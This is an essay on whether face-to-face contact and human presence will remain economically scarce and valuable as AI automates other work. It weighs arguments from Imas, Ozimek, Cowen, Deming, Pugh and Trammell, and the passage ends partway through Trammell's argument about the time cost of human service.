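# Will In-Person Interaction Remain a Human Bottleneck as AI Spreads?

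## What meeting in person does in an economy

In-person contact means that two or more people interact in the same place at the same time. Economists and geographers study it partly because cheap communication has done so little to displace it. A letter from London to New York once took weeks, and a video call between the two cities now costs next to nothing. Yet companies still fly staff across the Atlantic for meetings they could hold by video.

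*Global Business Travel Spending to Hit Record $1.71 Trillion in 2026* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a forecast by the Global Business Travel Association, a trade group, that the world will spend a record $1.71 trillion on business travel in 2026. The association expects about 1.84 billion trips, or roughly $930 a trip. It expects spending to rise 7.2% on 2025 but trips only 1.3%, so most of the increase is higher prices. Before the pandemic the world spent about $1.4 trillion, according to *Business travel, just like almost everything from pre-COVID life, is going back* (Morris, 2023), and the rise since then, a little over a fifth in dollars, may be no more than inflation. These figures don't show a boom in meetings, but the recovery is still surprising, because a great many firms had to work by video during the pandemic and found that they could. Business travel grew more strongly in earlier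 decades. *Face-to-Face, Buzz and Knowledge Bases*, by Asheim, Coenen and Vang, quotes an observation from 2004 that long-distance business travel had grown faster than output and trade for a quarter of a century, despite the fares and lost time.

Email made it easier to send messages, and AI makes it easier to write them and to do much of the analysis, drafting and planning that people do between meetings. For now, AI is also adding to travel. The travel association lists investment in AI and data centers among the causes of growth, since these projects send people to sites and customers.

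In *The Economic Geography of the Internet Age*, Leamer and Storper (2001) addressed an earlier version of this question, whether in-person interaction would remain a bottleneck as the internet spread. They wrote that the internet allows long-distance "conversations" but not "handshakes". It isn't obvious what a handshake does that a conversation does not.

### Four functions of contact

Many later writers start from a list by the geographer Michael Storper and the economist Anthony Venables. In *Buzz* (2004), they gave face-to-face contact four functions: it is an efficient way to communicate, helps to solve incentive problems, helps people to learn and to become members of a group, and motivates them. They built formal models of only two of the four.

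Meeting in person makes communication faster and clearer. If a homeowner points at a kitchen wall that has to go, the builder can frown and ask about the pipe behind it, and the homeowner can change the plan mid-sentence. By email, the same exchange would take two days and probably produce a misunderstanding. Asheim and colleagues quote the organization scholars Nitin Nohria and Robert Eccles, who in 1992 explained the difference by the speed of interruption, feedback and repair. Two people in a room send and receive at the same time, and each can correct the other almost instantly. Video recovers some of this advantage, and for a simple message the advantage isn't worth a trip.

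An incentive problem arises when what is best for each person is not best for the group. *Clean Evidence on Face-to-Face* (Frank 2009) illustrates this with two invented scenes. In the first, five businesspeople at lunch agree that a shared platform would benefit all their firms, and that the benefit would grow with everyone's effort. All of them feel they should work hard on it. In the second, the same remarks go round by email, and one recipient thinks it would be even better if the others did most of the work. The information is the same in both scenes, but letting the others down is more awkward at lunch.

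Socialization and learning are easiest to see in someone new to a job. A junior reporter can look up the spelling of a minister's name in the style guide, but learns how hard to push a reluctant source, and when to stop, by sitting near people who know. *The Functions of Social Interaction in the Knowledge-Creative Economy* (d'Ovidio and Gandini, 2019) describes how people who meet often absorb the codes and standards of judgment of their trade. Showing that they have absorbed them also signals to others that they belong, which helps them get paid work in trades where jobs come through contacts.

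Meeting in person also motivates people. A salesperson who has to present in the client's office will usually prepare harder than one who has to email some slides. The wish to impress, or at least not to look foolish, is stronger face to face. This function is perhaps the hardest to measure separately, because the person who prepares harder also communicates better and looks more committed.

Storper and Venables thought that face-to-face contact mattered most where information is incomplete, changes quickly and is hard to put in writing, as in much creative work. Routine purchases, such as reordering printer paper, don't require it.

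Asheim and colleagues accept much of this but object that the word "buzz" covers both meeting on purpose to work through a hard problem and being surrounded by an industry's rumors, recommendations and gossip, which travel fairly well by mailing list. They also argue that engineers and scientists need the deliberate meetings far more than the gossip, while people in film, theater and publishing need both. The claim that work needs contact may therefore be true of some industries and not others. d'Ovidio and Gandini add that online profiles and ratings now help build reputations, and that professionals mix online and in-person contact. In-person contact serves the four functions well, but other things may be able to serve them too.

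### Know-how, trust and signals

Three explanations recur when people argue that a meeting is hard to replace.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words, and that others learn by watching and doing. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". A baker who knows by touch when dough is ready cannot write down the feel of it, so an apprentice has to work at the same table, watching and practising. If much of what firms know is like this, text will not convey it, however easy text becomes to produce. Ash Amin and Patrick Cohendet argue that people who share a practice and a vocabulary can pass on such know-how from far away. Asheim and colleagues reply that this does not explain the growth of business travel.

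Trust is the willingness to act on the expectation that another person will not take advantage of you. A supplier who ships goods before payment trusts the buyer to pay. Many writers treat meeting as necessary for this kind of trust. Frank lists this claim among the usual reasons for face-to-face contact, but notes that something else, such as existing social bonds, might produce both the trust and the frequent meetings. People can also get the same assurance in other ways. A buyer on eBay can rely on a stranger's ratings, and a supplier can rely on a contract and the courts.

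A costly signal is an act that is informative because it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the quality it signals. An investor who flies eleven hours to see a founder gives up two days, which an investor with only an idle interest would not do. Frank describes the trip as a kind of launching cost. Meetings take time to reach, and nobody can meet a thousand people as quickly as they can email them, so meeting is worthwhile only for those who want a lasting relationship. An email is "just too cheap to signal commitment". Know-how and trust would be reasons to meet even if travel were instant and free, but an easier trip would be a weaker signal because the signal depends on the trouble people take.

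### Being there, being human, having hands

"Human contact" can mean any of three things, and AI bears on each of them differently.

Co-location means being in the same place, which is distinct from human involvement and physical work. If two executives who have dealt with each other by video for a year meet for dinner, the dinner adds only co-location. Each was already dealing with a human on the calls, and neither does physical work at the table.

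Human presence means that a person, not a machine, provides something or takes part in it, whether or not anyone meets that person. For example, a collector who buys a handmade print online might never meet the artist, but would pay less for an identical-looking print made by a machine. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, the economist Alex Imas used the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement.

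Bodily ability is the capacity to act on physical things, such as a plumber's ability to fix a leaking pipe. The pipe's owner may be out at work during the repair, and would be just as pleased if a machine had done it.

A capable repair robot would take over the plumber's work but not the printmaker's. Better video might reduce the number of dinners people hold in person, but it would not reduce the need for plumbers. An economy could therefore need many manual workers for years, and this would not be evidence that people value one another's company. Forecasts can confuse these kinds of demand because many jobs combine physical work, face-to-face contact and the fact that a human is doing the job. A nurse lifts the patient and is present at the bedside, and the patient may care a good deal that the nurse is a person. A machine that could do the lifting would replace only part of the job,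 possibly the part the patient values least.

### What makes something a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input that limits total output no matter how much of the other inputs you add. Suppose a project takes 50 weeks, with 10 spent on meetings and 40 on other work such as research, drafting and calculation. If AI makes the other work ten times as fast, those 40 weeks shrink to 4 and the project takes 14 weeks, about 3.6 times as fast as before. If the other work becomes a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.4 weeks, about 4.8 times as fast. Even if the other work became instant, the 10 weeks of meetings would remain, so the project could never be more than five times as fast.

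If meetings take up a fraction s of a project's time and nothing shortens them, speeding up the rest of the work can make the project at most 1/s times as fast. The limit is five times as fast if meetings take a fifth of the time, and twenty times if they take a twentieth. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs that can run only partly in parallel.

This limit assumes that all ten weeks of meetings are necessary, and they may not be. Firms hold some meetings out of habit, and others only because the rest of the work is slow and someone has to keep track of it. If five of the ten weeks are unnecessary, the limit rises from five times to ten. The limit could also fall, since a firm that drafts faster may have more to decide.

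AI is a complement of in-person meetings if having more of it raises the value of the meetings that remain, and a substitute if it lowers that value. Frank points out that phone calls, which look like a substitute for meetings, may be a complement, because calls and emails can settle the easy parts of a joint project and leave the hard parts for meeting in person. AI could be both at once. A consultancy that uses it to finish an analysis in a day can take on more clients, and each client wants to meet someone, so the people who do the meeting become more valuable. But if two firms let software settle a routine supply contract, they skip a meeting they would once have held.

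### Output, pay and a say

Even if in-person contact turns out to limit output, it may not pay well. Pay depends on how scarce the suitable people are, as well as on how badly the project needs them. In the 50-week project, meetings end up taking all of the remaining time, but if almost anyone could attend them, the firm would not need to pay attendees much. If the client trusts only two people, those two can charge a great deal.

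Workers' total pay and the labor share can move in opposite directions. The labor share is the part of all income that people receive for work, rather than for owning capital such as machines, buildings and software. If an economy's income grows from 100 to 1,000 through automation, and workers' pay grows from 60 to 100, workers are two thirds better off, but the labor share has fallen from 60% to 10%. Someone who says that human contact will "keep its value" could mean either measure.

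Being present may well help people influence decisions, but it doesn't give them the right to decide. A majority shareholder who has never attended a meeting can replace the whole board, while a waiter at the board's lunch has no say in its decisions. A worker could be indispensable to output, or well paid, and still have neither influence over decisions nor the right to make them.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects human presence to gain value as machines make other things cheap, because people will stay scarce when most goods are abundant. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell starts from the point that labor's share of income falls toward zero in the standard models of far-reaching automation. In an exchange with Imas, he doubts that a taste for the human touch will keep that share up over the long run. On the remaining view,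 firms will redesign production to need little human contact, and the ten weeks of meetings will disappear like the forty weeks of drafting.

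## The view that human presence gains value as machines make other things cheap

Imas develops the optimistic view most fully. He supposes that machines can make everything people now make, and argues that customers would then spend a growing share of their money on the relational sector.

Imas's first example is Starbucks. Machines can make coffee easily, and the company spent years automating its stores and cutting staff. But its chief executive, Brian Niccol, concluded that ceramic cups, good seats and handwritten notes persuaded customers to stay, and Starbucks now hires more baristas per store. This is weak evidence, because one chain may simply have cut too many staff. Imas nevertheless expects the same shift across rich economies, and he offers a theory of why.

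### Where the savings go

The theory starts from the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Americans eat no less than they did, but a person can only eat so much. As machinery made farms more productive, food got cheaper and took up less of people's income, and workers moved into factories and then into services. Economists call such shifts structural change. Imas expects AI to make most other goods cheaper in the same way, so that they too take up less of people's income.

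Suppose a household spends $80 a week on things it doesn't mind a machine making and $20 on piano lessons, which it wants from a person. AI then cuts the price of the machine-made things by three quarters. The household can now buy the same things for $40, leaving $60. If it spends $40 of the $60 on more human services, their share of its budget rises from 20% to 60%. If it spends the whole $60 on machine-made things, the share stays at 20%. Imas gives reasons to expect an outcome like the first. Trammell expects inventors to keep coming up with new machine-made things for the household to spend the $60 on.

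Economists split a change like this into a price effect, which comes from one thing getting cheaper relative to another, and an income effect, which comes from households getting richer. Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that income effects explain over 75% of past structural change. As people get richer, they shift toward goods with a high income elasticity, meaning that purchases rise by more than 1% when income rises by 1%. If human services are such goods, spending would move toward them even if machines made them cheaper too.

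That estimate covers the long shift from farms to factories to services, and services include banks and phone companies as well as nurseries. It is good evidence that richer people want different things, but much weaker evidence that they want things provided by other people. Imas tries to support the second point with data on what rich households buy and a claim about desire.

Imas thinks people won't reach a point where they have enough human services, as they do with food, because they don't want them only for their practical benefits. People want some things partly because others want them and can't have them, an idea he takes from the French theorist René Girard, and this kind of comparison has no natural stopping point. In an experiment with Kristof Madarasz, Imas told participants that a random subset of people would be unable to get a product, and willingness to pay for it roughly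 doubled. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and the exclusion was random, so it didn't indicate quality.

Things can be exclusive without involving people, as a beachfront plot is, and Imas grants that land, energy and computing power may absorb a great deal of income. He links exclusivity to human work because people in his experiments with art prints seemed to regard anything made with AI as endlessly reproducible. That explanation fits a handmade suit better than it fits nursing, since patients don't want other people to go without care. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put more weight on a preference for empathy and connection with another person.

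He also said there that performers such as ballerinas are the wrong example, because much of the human work he has in mind is part of an ordinary job. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. Suppose AI took over everything except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients would pay more for a person to do that part, it would belong to the relational sector. Researchers could test this by asking people what they would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and what they would pay if a human kept one of the tasks. Imas says economists don't have this data and he can't make a forecast without it. Horses disappeared from the roads because nobody cared what pulled the cart. His account works only if people care who serves them, in enough jobs and by enough to pay for it.

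In Imas's theory, the customer is paying for a person's involvement, which doesn't require them to meet. Many of the jobs on his list, such as childcare, nursing and hospitality, do happen face to face, but a therapist on a video call would count as much as one in an office.

### Why rising costs might be good news

Imas adds a second mechanism, Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s using the example of a string quartet. Suppose factory workers and musicians all earn $20 an hour. A lamp takes one hour of work and a concert takes eight (four players for two hours), so the lamp costs $20 and the concert $160. Then the factory learns to make a lamp in half an hour, and its workers' pay doubles to $40 an hour. The lamp still costs $20. The concert still takes eight hours of work, but the hall has to pay the musicians $40 an hour too or lose them to the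 factory. The concert now costs $320, as much as 16 lamps instead of 8.

The Week's *How a productivity phenomenon explains the unraveling of America* illustrates this with Agatha Christie's remark that she had never expected to be rich enough to own a car or too poor to keep servants. Servants became expensive partly because cars became more affordable.

Imas, following the writer Saffron Huang, calls cost disease "a feature, not a bug", though people usually complain about it because it pushes up the price of schools and hospitals. Most of what a family pays for care goes to wages. If human services keep getting more expensive relative to everything else, and people keep buying them, a growing share of the economy's spending goes to the sector that employs people.

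AI may break this step in Baumol's argument. Violinists get a raise because the lamp factory would otherwise hire them. If AI runs the factory without workers, nobody is bidding for the violinists, and former lamp makers may look for work as music teachers. Human services would then become more expensive only if demand for them grew more than the supply of people offering them. That depends on who has money to spend. In an earlier essay, Imas showed that an economy could shrink if AI took over most paid work while the owners of capital already had everything they wanted. He now thinks the desire for exclusivity makes this less likely, because owners would keep wanting new things from other people.

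Employment in health and social care has grown three to four times as fast as total payrolls in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023, according to Haver Analytics. This looks like cost disease, but the firm attributes it mainly to aging populations and backlogs from long COVID. Care also takes a lot of physical work that machines can't yet do. For both reasons, the figures are weak evidence about whether patients want a person to care for them.

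Baumol later softened his example, writing in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity (Coey 2025). A recording lets four violinists play to millions. This kind of substitute fails only for people who insist on live humans, and Coey thinks the future economy depends partly on how many of them there are.

### What Imas leaves open

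Imas argues that spending and jobs in rich countries will move toward the relational sector. He says labor's share of income may well shrink, but that demand for the relational sector will keep it well above zero. He cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that higher-income households spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services, even as technology pushes the overall labor share down.

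He limits the claim to rich countries because the shift depends on rising incomes. A country that relies on exporting cheap goods could lose its factories and have too few well-off customers at home to support therapists and personal chefs. He also concedes that a tailor whose personal touch sells the suit may still work for someone who keeps much of the extra money.

Pay in the relational sector is harder to predict than the sector's size. Imas describes a framework by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. When accounting software took over the simple parts of bookkeeping, the remaining work became more specialized, so fewer people qualified and wages rose. When inventory systems took over the hard parts of warehouse work, more people could do the job and wages fell. Imas's doctor looks more like the warehouse worker,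 because if AI makes the diagnosis and the doctor only delivers it kindly, many people without medical degrees could do the job.

### The human touch and the return of charisma

The economist Adam Ozimek draws a similar conclusion from history in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, and hotels and bars still hire pianists. Restaurants still employ waiters, even though tablets can take orders and payments. Ozimek infers that customers are buying something besides the music or the order-taking. He thinks the human touch is a normal good, one that people buy more of as their incomes rise, though he admits that empirical evidence is hard to find.

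Ozimek mentions some jobs that didn't survive, and looking only at those that did would make this argument too easy to support. Cinemas stopped hiring musicians when films got sound, and factories now make almost all furniture. He also concedes that AI could push the value of some people's work below the lowest wage they would accept.

Ozimek's answer is political. If governments redistribute the gains from AI, many more people will be able to afford fine dining and personal trainers. If the resulting jobs pay badly, the government can subsidize wages. A subsidy only works if there is some demand for human work, and Ozimek relies on people's taste for the human touch to provide it. On this view, solving the violinists' problem depends on whether voters will pay for these policies.

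Most of Ozimek's examples involve people in the same room, such as a bar band or a salesperson with a customer, but his most expensive example involves an artist who had been dead for decades. Somebody paid $2 million for a Picasso that turned out to be a forgery, and the owner was unhappy even though the copy looked perfect.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind in London, that AI lowers the return on knowing things, so people will compete more on charisma, looks and face-to-face dealings. He has acted on this view, and refused to give the talk by video. Since GPT-4 came out, he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances as before, and he writes less. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen has shifted two thirds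 of his working time toward mentoring and speaking, and that he expects elite lawyers and consultants to lose status.

Cowen also foresees a new kind of travel. Countries will adopt AI at different speeds, and he thinks the slower ones will want people from the faster ones, mostly Americans and perhaps Britons, to come and help. In his example, Peruvians may want a version of AI that preserves how they do things, and they will want a human visitor to listen to their worries and reassure them in person, even if an AI system could do it better.

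Cowen's own calendar is weak evidence about other people's prospects, because he was already famous when GPT-4 arrived and audiences come to see someone whose writing they know. He says it will be harder for a newcomer to become the next Tyler Cowen. If everyone whose knowledge has lost value takes up public speaking, most speakers' fees should fall. Cowen also expects physical presence to carry less authority in some settings. He predicts that people will ask an AI model their questions about the Bible, which may leave the pastor with little to do on Sunday except sing a hymn.

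### Learning about one person at a time

These arguments are all about what customers want. David Deming, an economist and dean of Harvard College, thinks nobody can yet settle whether people will keep paying for human company, so he argues from the supply side. On his Substack blog, forklightning, he claims that people will keep doing work that involves social interaction because that is where machines outperform them least. He bases this on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which compares what each party gives up by doing a task.

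Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or settle 4 client disputes, and a person can write 1 report or settle 1 dispute. The AI gives up 25 reports for each dispute it settles, while the person gives up only 1. If a firm has one hour of each and one dispute to settle, it gets 100 reports when the person settles the dispute. When the AI settles it, the firm gets 75 reports from the AI and 1 from the person, or 76 in all. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in settling disputes, even though the AI settles them four times as fast.

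Deming expects this because people learn from much less data than AI models do. He cites an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people need between several thousand and a million times fewer examples. For a task like coding, the inefficiency hardly matters, because a model can learn at enormous expense and then repeat the task millions of times. In relationships, the learning has to be repeated for every person, because what you learn about one colleague does not transfer well to the next, and both of them keep changing.

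Older evidence suggests that the labor market rewards social skills. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), Deming found that jobs with a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American labor force between 1980 and 2012, while jobs heavy in math but less social shrank by 3.3 points. He explained this with a model in which social skills make it easier for workers to divide up tasks and coordinate.

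The evidence that AI is bad at this is more fragile. In one experiment that forklightning describes, a player had to choose a route across a grid so that an onlooker could guess which of two restaurants the player preferred. A good way to signal this is to step away from the unwanted restaurant first. About 60% of people sent a subtle signal of this kind, while GPT-4 did so in 9% of its attempts. In another experiment, people and language models watched someone play a game and predicted the next moves. The models did slightly better than people when the player was, for example, greedy, and much worse when the player reversed the usual pattern. People also improved as they watched more rounds and carried what they had learned into a new game, while the models did neither.

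GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is several generations old. Deming says he could find no such tests on GPT-5-class models or on Claude Fable, and that the newest models may already be better than people at these tasks. He accepts that AI beats people at reading emotions in faces, but replies that his argument is about how machines learn and doesn't depend on their test scores. However, learning from little data is an advantage only where data is scarce. An AI system that sat in on every meeting and read every message would have far more information about each colleague than any of them has about the others, so it might not need to learn efficiently.

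Of all the arguments here, Deming's depends least on meeting in person. It doesn't even require the client to care whether the other party is human. Body language helps, but people can build a shared history over the phone. One of his better pieces of evidence is a study of written chat logs by Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2025), which found that language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up.

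### Whether the work would pay

Deming adds two caveats. First, the AI's time must cost something. If the firm in the example could run a second copy of the system for free, it would have one copy write reports and the other settle the dispute, and would hardly need the person. Deming credits this objection to Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluator METR. Second, comparative advantage does not predict how high wages will be.

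The AI can settle the dispute in fifteen minutes, so the firm will never pay a person more to settle it than fifteen minutes of the AI's time costs. If the AI costs $40 an hour, the person can earn at most $10. If it costs $4 an hour, the most is $1. The economics site Econlib describes a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. Econlib also reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024.

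Patel noted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a leading Nvidia chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, because better models had made more valuable uses possible. This supports Deming's first caveat for now, since an hour on that chip has plenty of other uses. But the limit on the person's pay also depends on how much chip time one dispute takes, which can fall faster than rents rise.

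In his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith, an economics writer who has popularized the argument from comparative advantage, claims only that people might always have such jobs, whatever AI can do. According to Deming, Smith dismisses the human touch as a sales pitch by AI companies. Yet a taste for the human touch is the one thing that would remove the limit on pay, because if the client will only settle with a person, the firm can't replace that person at any price of computing. Without the taste for the human touch in Imas's argument, the comparative advantage in Deming's can still keep people in work, but it probably can't keep them well paid.

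In *Management skills are real and measurable*, the last part of his podcast series on AI and work, Deming says that nobody, himself included, knows whether human work will pay. He finds hope in the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one bad step ruins the whole product. For example, a person might raise the success rate of the last step from 80% to 90% on a $1 million contract that pays out only if ten steps all go right. If the other nine steps each succeed 90% of the time, all nine go right only 39% of the time, and the person adds about $39,000 on average. If AI gets each of the nine right 99.9% of the time, the person adds about $99,000.

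That is the person's value to the firm, but the person might receive little of it. Deming reports that a good store manager at a South American retail chain added $180,000 to $240,000 a year in profit and received a small fraction of that in pay. He also cites a finding that skill at managing people and skill at managing AI agents have a correlation of 0.81. Good managers may therefore do well with AI, though perhaps with fewer people to manage. Deming says the hopeful case fails if AI becomes good at social interaction too.

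### Connective labor

Allison Pugh, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, worries less about whether human contact has value than about what employers do to it. She calls the work of "seeing the other and having the other feel seen" connective labor, and studied it for her book *The Last Human Job* (2024). According to *The Irreducible Link*, Thomé's (2025) review of the book, she conducted about 100 interviews, mostly with therapists, doctors and teachers, and spent 300 hours observing in places such as clinics and schools. Pugh found that the work is hard to script because it takes spontaneity and a feel for the other person's emotions. Even mistakes can help, because an apology can strengthen a relationship.

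Employers still script work that depends on human connection. Pugh told Eisenberg, in *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*, that nobody sets out to automate a good relationship with a therapist. Managers impose checklists and time limits, the relationship gets worse, and replacing the therapist with a machine then seems like a small loss. If she is right, patients may switch to an app because the alternative is a rushed person reading from a form, not because they are indifferent to people. She also finds it eerie how readily people feel heard by machines.

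Her forecasts are therefore gloomier than Imas's, though both think people will want human contact. In one, machines take the easy cases and pass the hard ones to people, as airlines do with phone calls. In another, people do only the emotional work while machines do the thinking, and Pugh can imagine poorer schools saving money by employing only "professional feelers". In the third, which she finds the most insidious, the rich are served by people while the poor get bots. Some human presence would remain in the economy in all three, and in the last it would be a luxury, as Imas's theory predicts. But it would employ far fewer people if only a few customers bought it than if most households could afford it.

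Pugh's argument comes closer than Imas's or Deming's to requiring people to be in the same room, because the workers she studies use their bodies to convey what they don't say. But her own research includes an exception in the coaches Thomé describes, who work for counseling apps and are given a script. They end up departing from it to respond to the person on the other end, so they do connective labor at a distance, and they get no reward for it.

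## The view that human presence stays valued but becomes a small part of the economy

Philip Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, shares much of Imas's view of what people want but expects the labor share to fall toward zero. His Forethought essay is about what he calls human-intrinsic goods, which by definition need a human provider. A concert by human performers is one example, because a robot band playing the same notes equally well would be a different kind of event. Trammell assumes that machines can do everything else, including building more machines. He then asks when a taste for human-intrinsic goods would keep most income flowing to workers, starting with a case in which it does.

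### How a mild taste could take over the economy

In this case people buy only two things, machine-made goods and human service, and their satisfaction follows a formula:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Here u is one person's satisfaction, K is the amount of machine-made goods that person gets, L is the amount of human service, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The term e^−K is 1 when K is zero and shrinks toward zero as K grows. Machine-made goods can therefore never give a person more than 10 units of satisfaction, and human service can never give more than 1. In this model, nobody needs human service or is ever desperate for it.

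L stays at 1 because there is at most one worker per person, while K grows as machines build more machines. Prices become proportional to marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more of something, because people move money toward whichever brings more satisfaction per dollar, goods or human service, until the two are equal. The marginal utility of machine-made goods is 10e^−K, and that of human service is e^−L, or 0.37 when L is 1. Multiplying each by its quantity gives what people spend on it.

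| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human service | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between K = 5 and K = 10, people get twice as many machine-made goods, but each unit is worth about 1/148 as much, so total spending on them falls to about 1/74 of what it was. Spending on human service stays the same, so it makes up almost all of what remains.

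The formula also makes human service a luxury. At K = 5, someone with less than about 40% of the average budget buys none of it, the average person spends about half their money on it, and the richest spend close to five sixths. This resembles Pugh's gloomiest forecast, in which people serve the rich and the poor get bots, even though workers as a group do very well.

Trammell thinks economists tend to miss this possibility because their standard models treat output as a single good that can become either consumption or new machines. In those models, human work can stay a bottleneck only if it limits both. He finds it more plausible that robots will build robots without human help while people still want human singers. Human service would then limit how satisfied people can be without limiting how fast machines multiply.

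The result requires that human service be the only thing that stays scarce and that people run out of uses for machine-made goods. Trammell doubts both conditions.

### What else could absorb the money

Machines can't make more natural beaches, historical artifacts or airspace for private jets, and patents will keep some other goods scarce. Suppose people want beach land as much as human service, and there is one unit of it per person. The labor share at K = 10 is then 50% instead of 99%. With ten goods like beach land, it is 9%. Trammell concedes that natural resources are far from dominating the economy today. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, about the same as arts, entertainment and recreation.

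He adds a category he calls contest goods, such as weapons, cybersecurity, legal services and marketing, which are valuable because they help someone beat a rival. Suppose two companies are fighting over a patent worth $100 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work the two pay for. Each does best to spend $25 million. If AI makes legal work ten times cheaper, both buy ten times as much and still have an even chance of winning. Each still spends $25 million, so neither has saved any money to spend on people.

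In Trammell's central case, a contest takes a constant share of spending however cheap the means of competing become. If extra legal work stops mattering once both sides have made their arguments, the share spent on it will fall. If the larger army almost always wins, military spending could take a growing share indefinitely. He assumes that human involvement adds nothing to a side's chances of winning, which is more plausible for missiles than for salespeople.

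Some people may also never have enough machines. Trammell gives the example of a utilitarian who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible and would use spare machines to create happy artificial minds. For this person, the billionth machine does as much good as the first. Others might want endless extra years of life. Such people have a reason to save more than everyone else, which would increase their share of wealth over time. Suppose two people start out equally rich. One reinvests everything at 10% a year, and the other spends half the return on concerts, so their wealth grows at 5%. The saver owns 91% of their combined wealth after 50 years and 99% after 100 years. If the saver wants only machines, the economy will mostly produce machines.

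When Trammell and Imas discussed this with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas replied that the great industrialists of the past eventually died, and that many of them built libraries before they did. Imas also expected the return on building machines to fall once people had enough of them, which would push the rich to consume more. Trammell answered that some people already want to accumulate without limit, but that so far their heirs and foundations have dispersed the money. Much longer lives would change that, as would trusts that reinvest forever. Imas had no reply to the point that a few people who accumulate without limit might be enough.

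Trammell uses a similar argument against the idea that status will keep people employed. Imas expects the rich to keep wanting what others can't have, and to find it in human work. Trammell agrees that they will bid up the price of scarce things, including human service, for a while. But a billionaire can also win status by owning a sports team, a newspaper or a rocket company, or by ranking high on a list of the richest people. Those who compete by accumulating wealth will end up with more money than those who compete by hiring an entourage. Even if Imas is right that the desire to outdo others has no limit, it could create very few jobs.

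### New things to buy

Trammell uses the history of Mongolia to argue that new products can keep the share of spending on human performance small. In the year 1000, most Mongolians produced horses, cheese and yurts, and a few sang. An economist applying the formula above could have predicted that people would eventually spend nearly all their money on songs. Production of the other goods would improve, but a family can use only so many of them, while a song would always take a singer the same time to perform. A thousand years later, the share spent on songs is still close to zero because people invented goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses can replace.

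To capture this, Trammell replaces the fixed ceiling of 10 with a number N that can rise:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

Suppose K = 100, with one unit of human service per person as before. The labor share is 99% if N is still 10, but 1% if inventors have meanwhile raised N to 100. People's tastes are otherwise the same in both cases, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether new products keep pace with the growing supply of machines. Trammell thinks they will, because AI would also be doing the inventing. He also expects research itself to absorb a growing share of income. In the United States, it has risen from under 1% of GDP before 1950 to 3.5% today. People will think of new kinds of human service too, but what a person can do is far more limited than what a superintelligent machine could make.

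Something similar happened to Coca-Cola Original on a small scale. Its share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today. The company had an advantage over workers because it could restrict its own supply to keep the price up. But its rivals kept inventing new drinks instead of flooding the market with a single alternative, which would have become worthless.

A machine can't be human in the way that a rival drink can be sweet and fizzy, but Trammell thinks this matters less than it appears to, because a substitute doesn't have to resemble what it displaces. The *Mona Lisa*, the world's most valuable painting, is worth around $900 million, based on an old insurance valuation adjusted for inflation. *The Da Vinci Code* took about $1.2 billion in theaters, in today's money. The film is very different from the painting, but both compete for what people spend on entertainment.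 Trammell concedes that human identity may be a stronger defense than a soda brand. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play it far better.

For evidence on the whole economy, Trammell uses the same Hubmer study that Imas cites. Hubmer found that richer households favor labor-intensive goods and that machines have been getting cheaper, both of which should have helped workers. The American labor share fell anyway because firms kept finding new uses for capital. Trammell compares this with oil, which began as lamp fuel and took a growing share of GDP as people found uses for it in cars, jets and plastic.

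How far the labor share has fallen is disputed. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fall came before any AI boom. But *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (econjared) cites an estimate that about a third of the decline comes from business owners who now take their income in a form that statisticians no longer count as pay. In the conversation with Patel, Imas cited work by Atkinson that finds no fall at all if the accounting stays constant. If that is right, technology has offset the taste for human work without outweighing it, and Trammell's best macroeconomic evidence is much weaker.

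On the podcast, Trammell said his central prediction was that spending on human performers would stay negligible, but he added that it "could go either way".

### What an hour with a person costs

Nothing so far makes human service less enjoyable in itself. Trammell's argument about time does, and it bears most directly on meeting in person. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1965 that the main cost of consuming something is often the time it takes. A free ticket to a dull play still costs an evening. To show what follows, Trammell changes the formula again:

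u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

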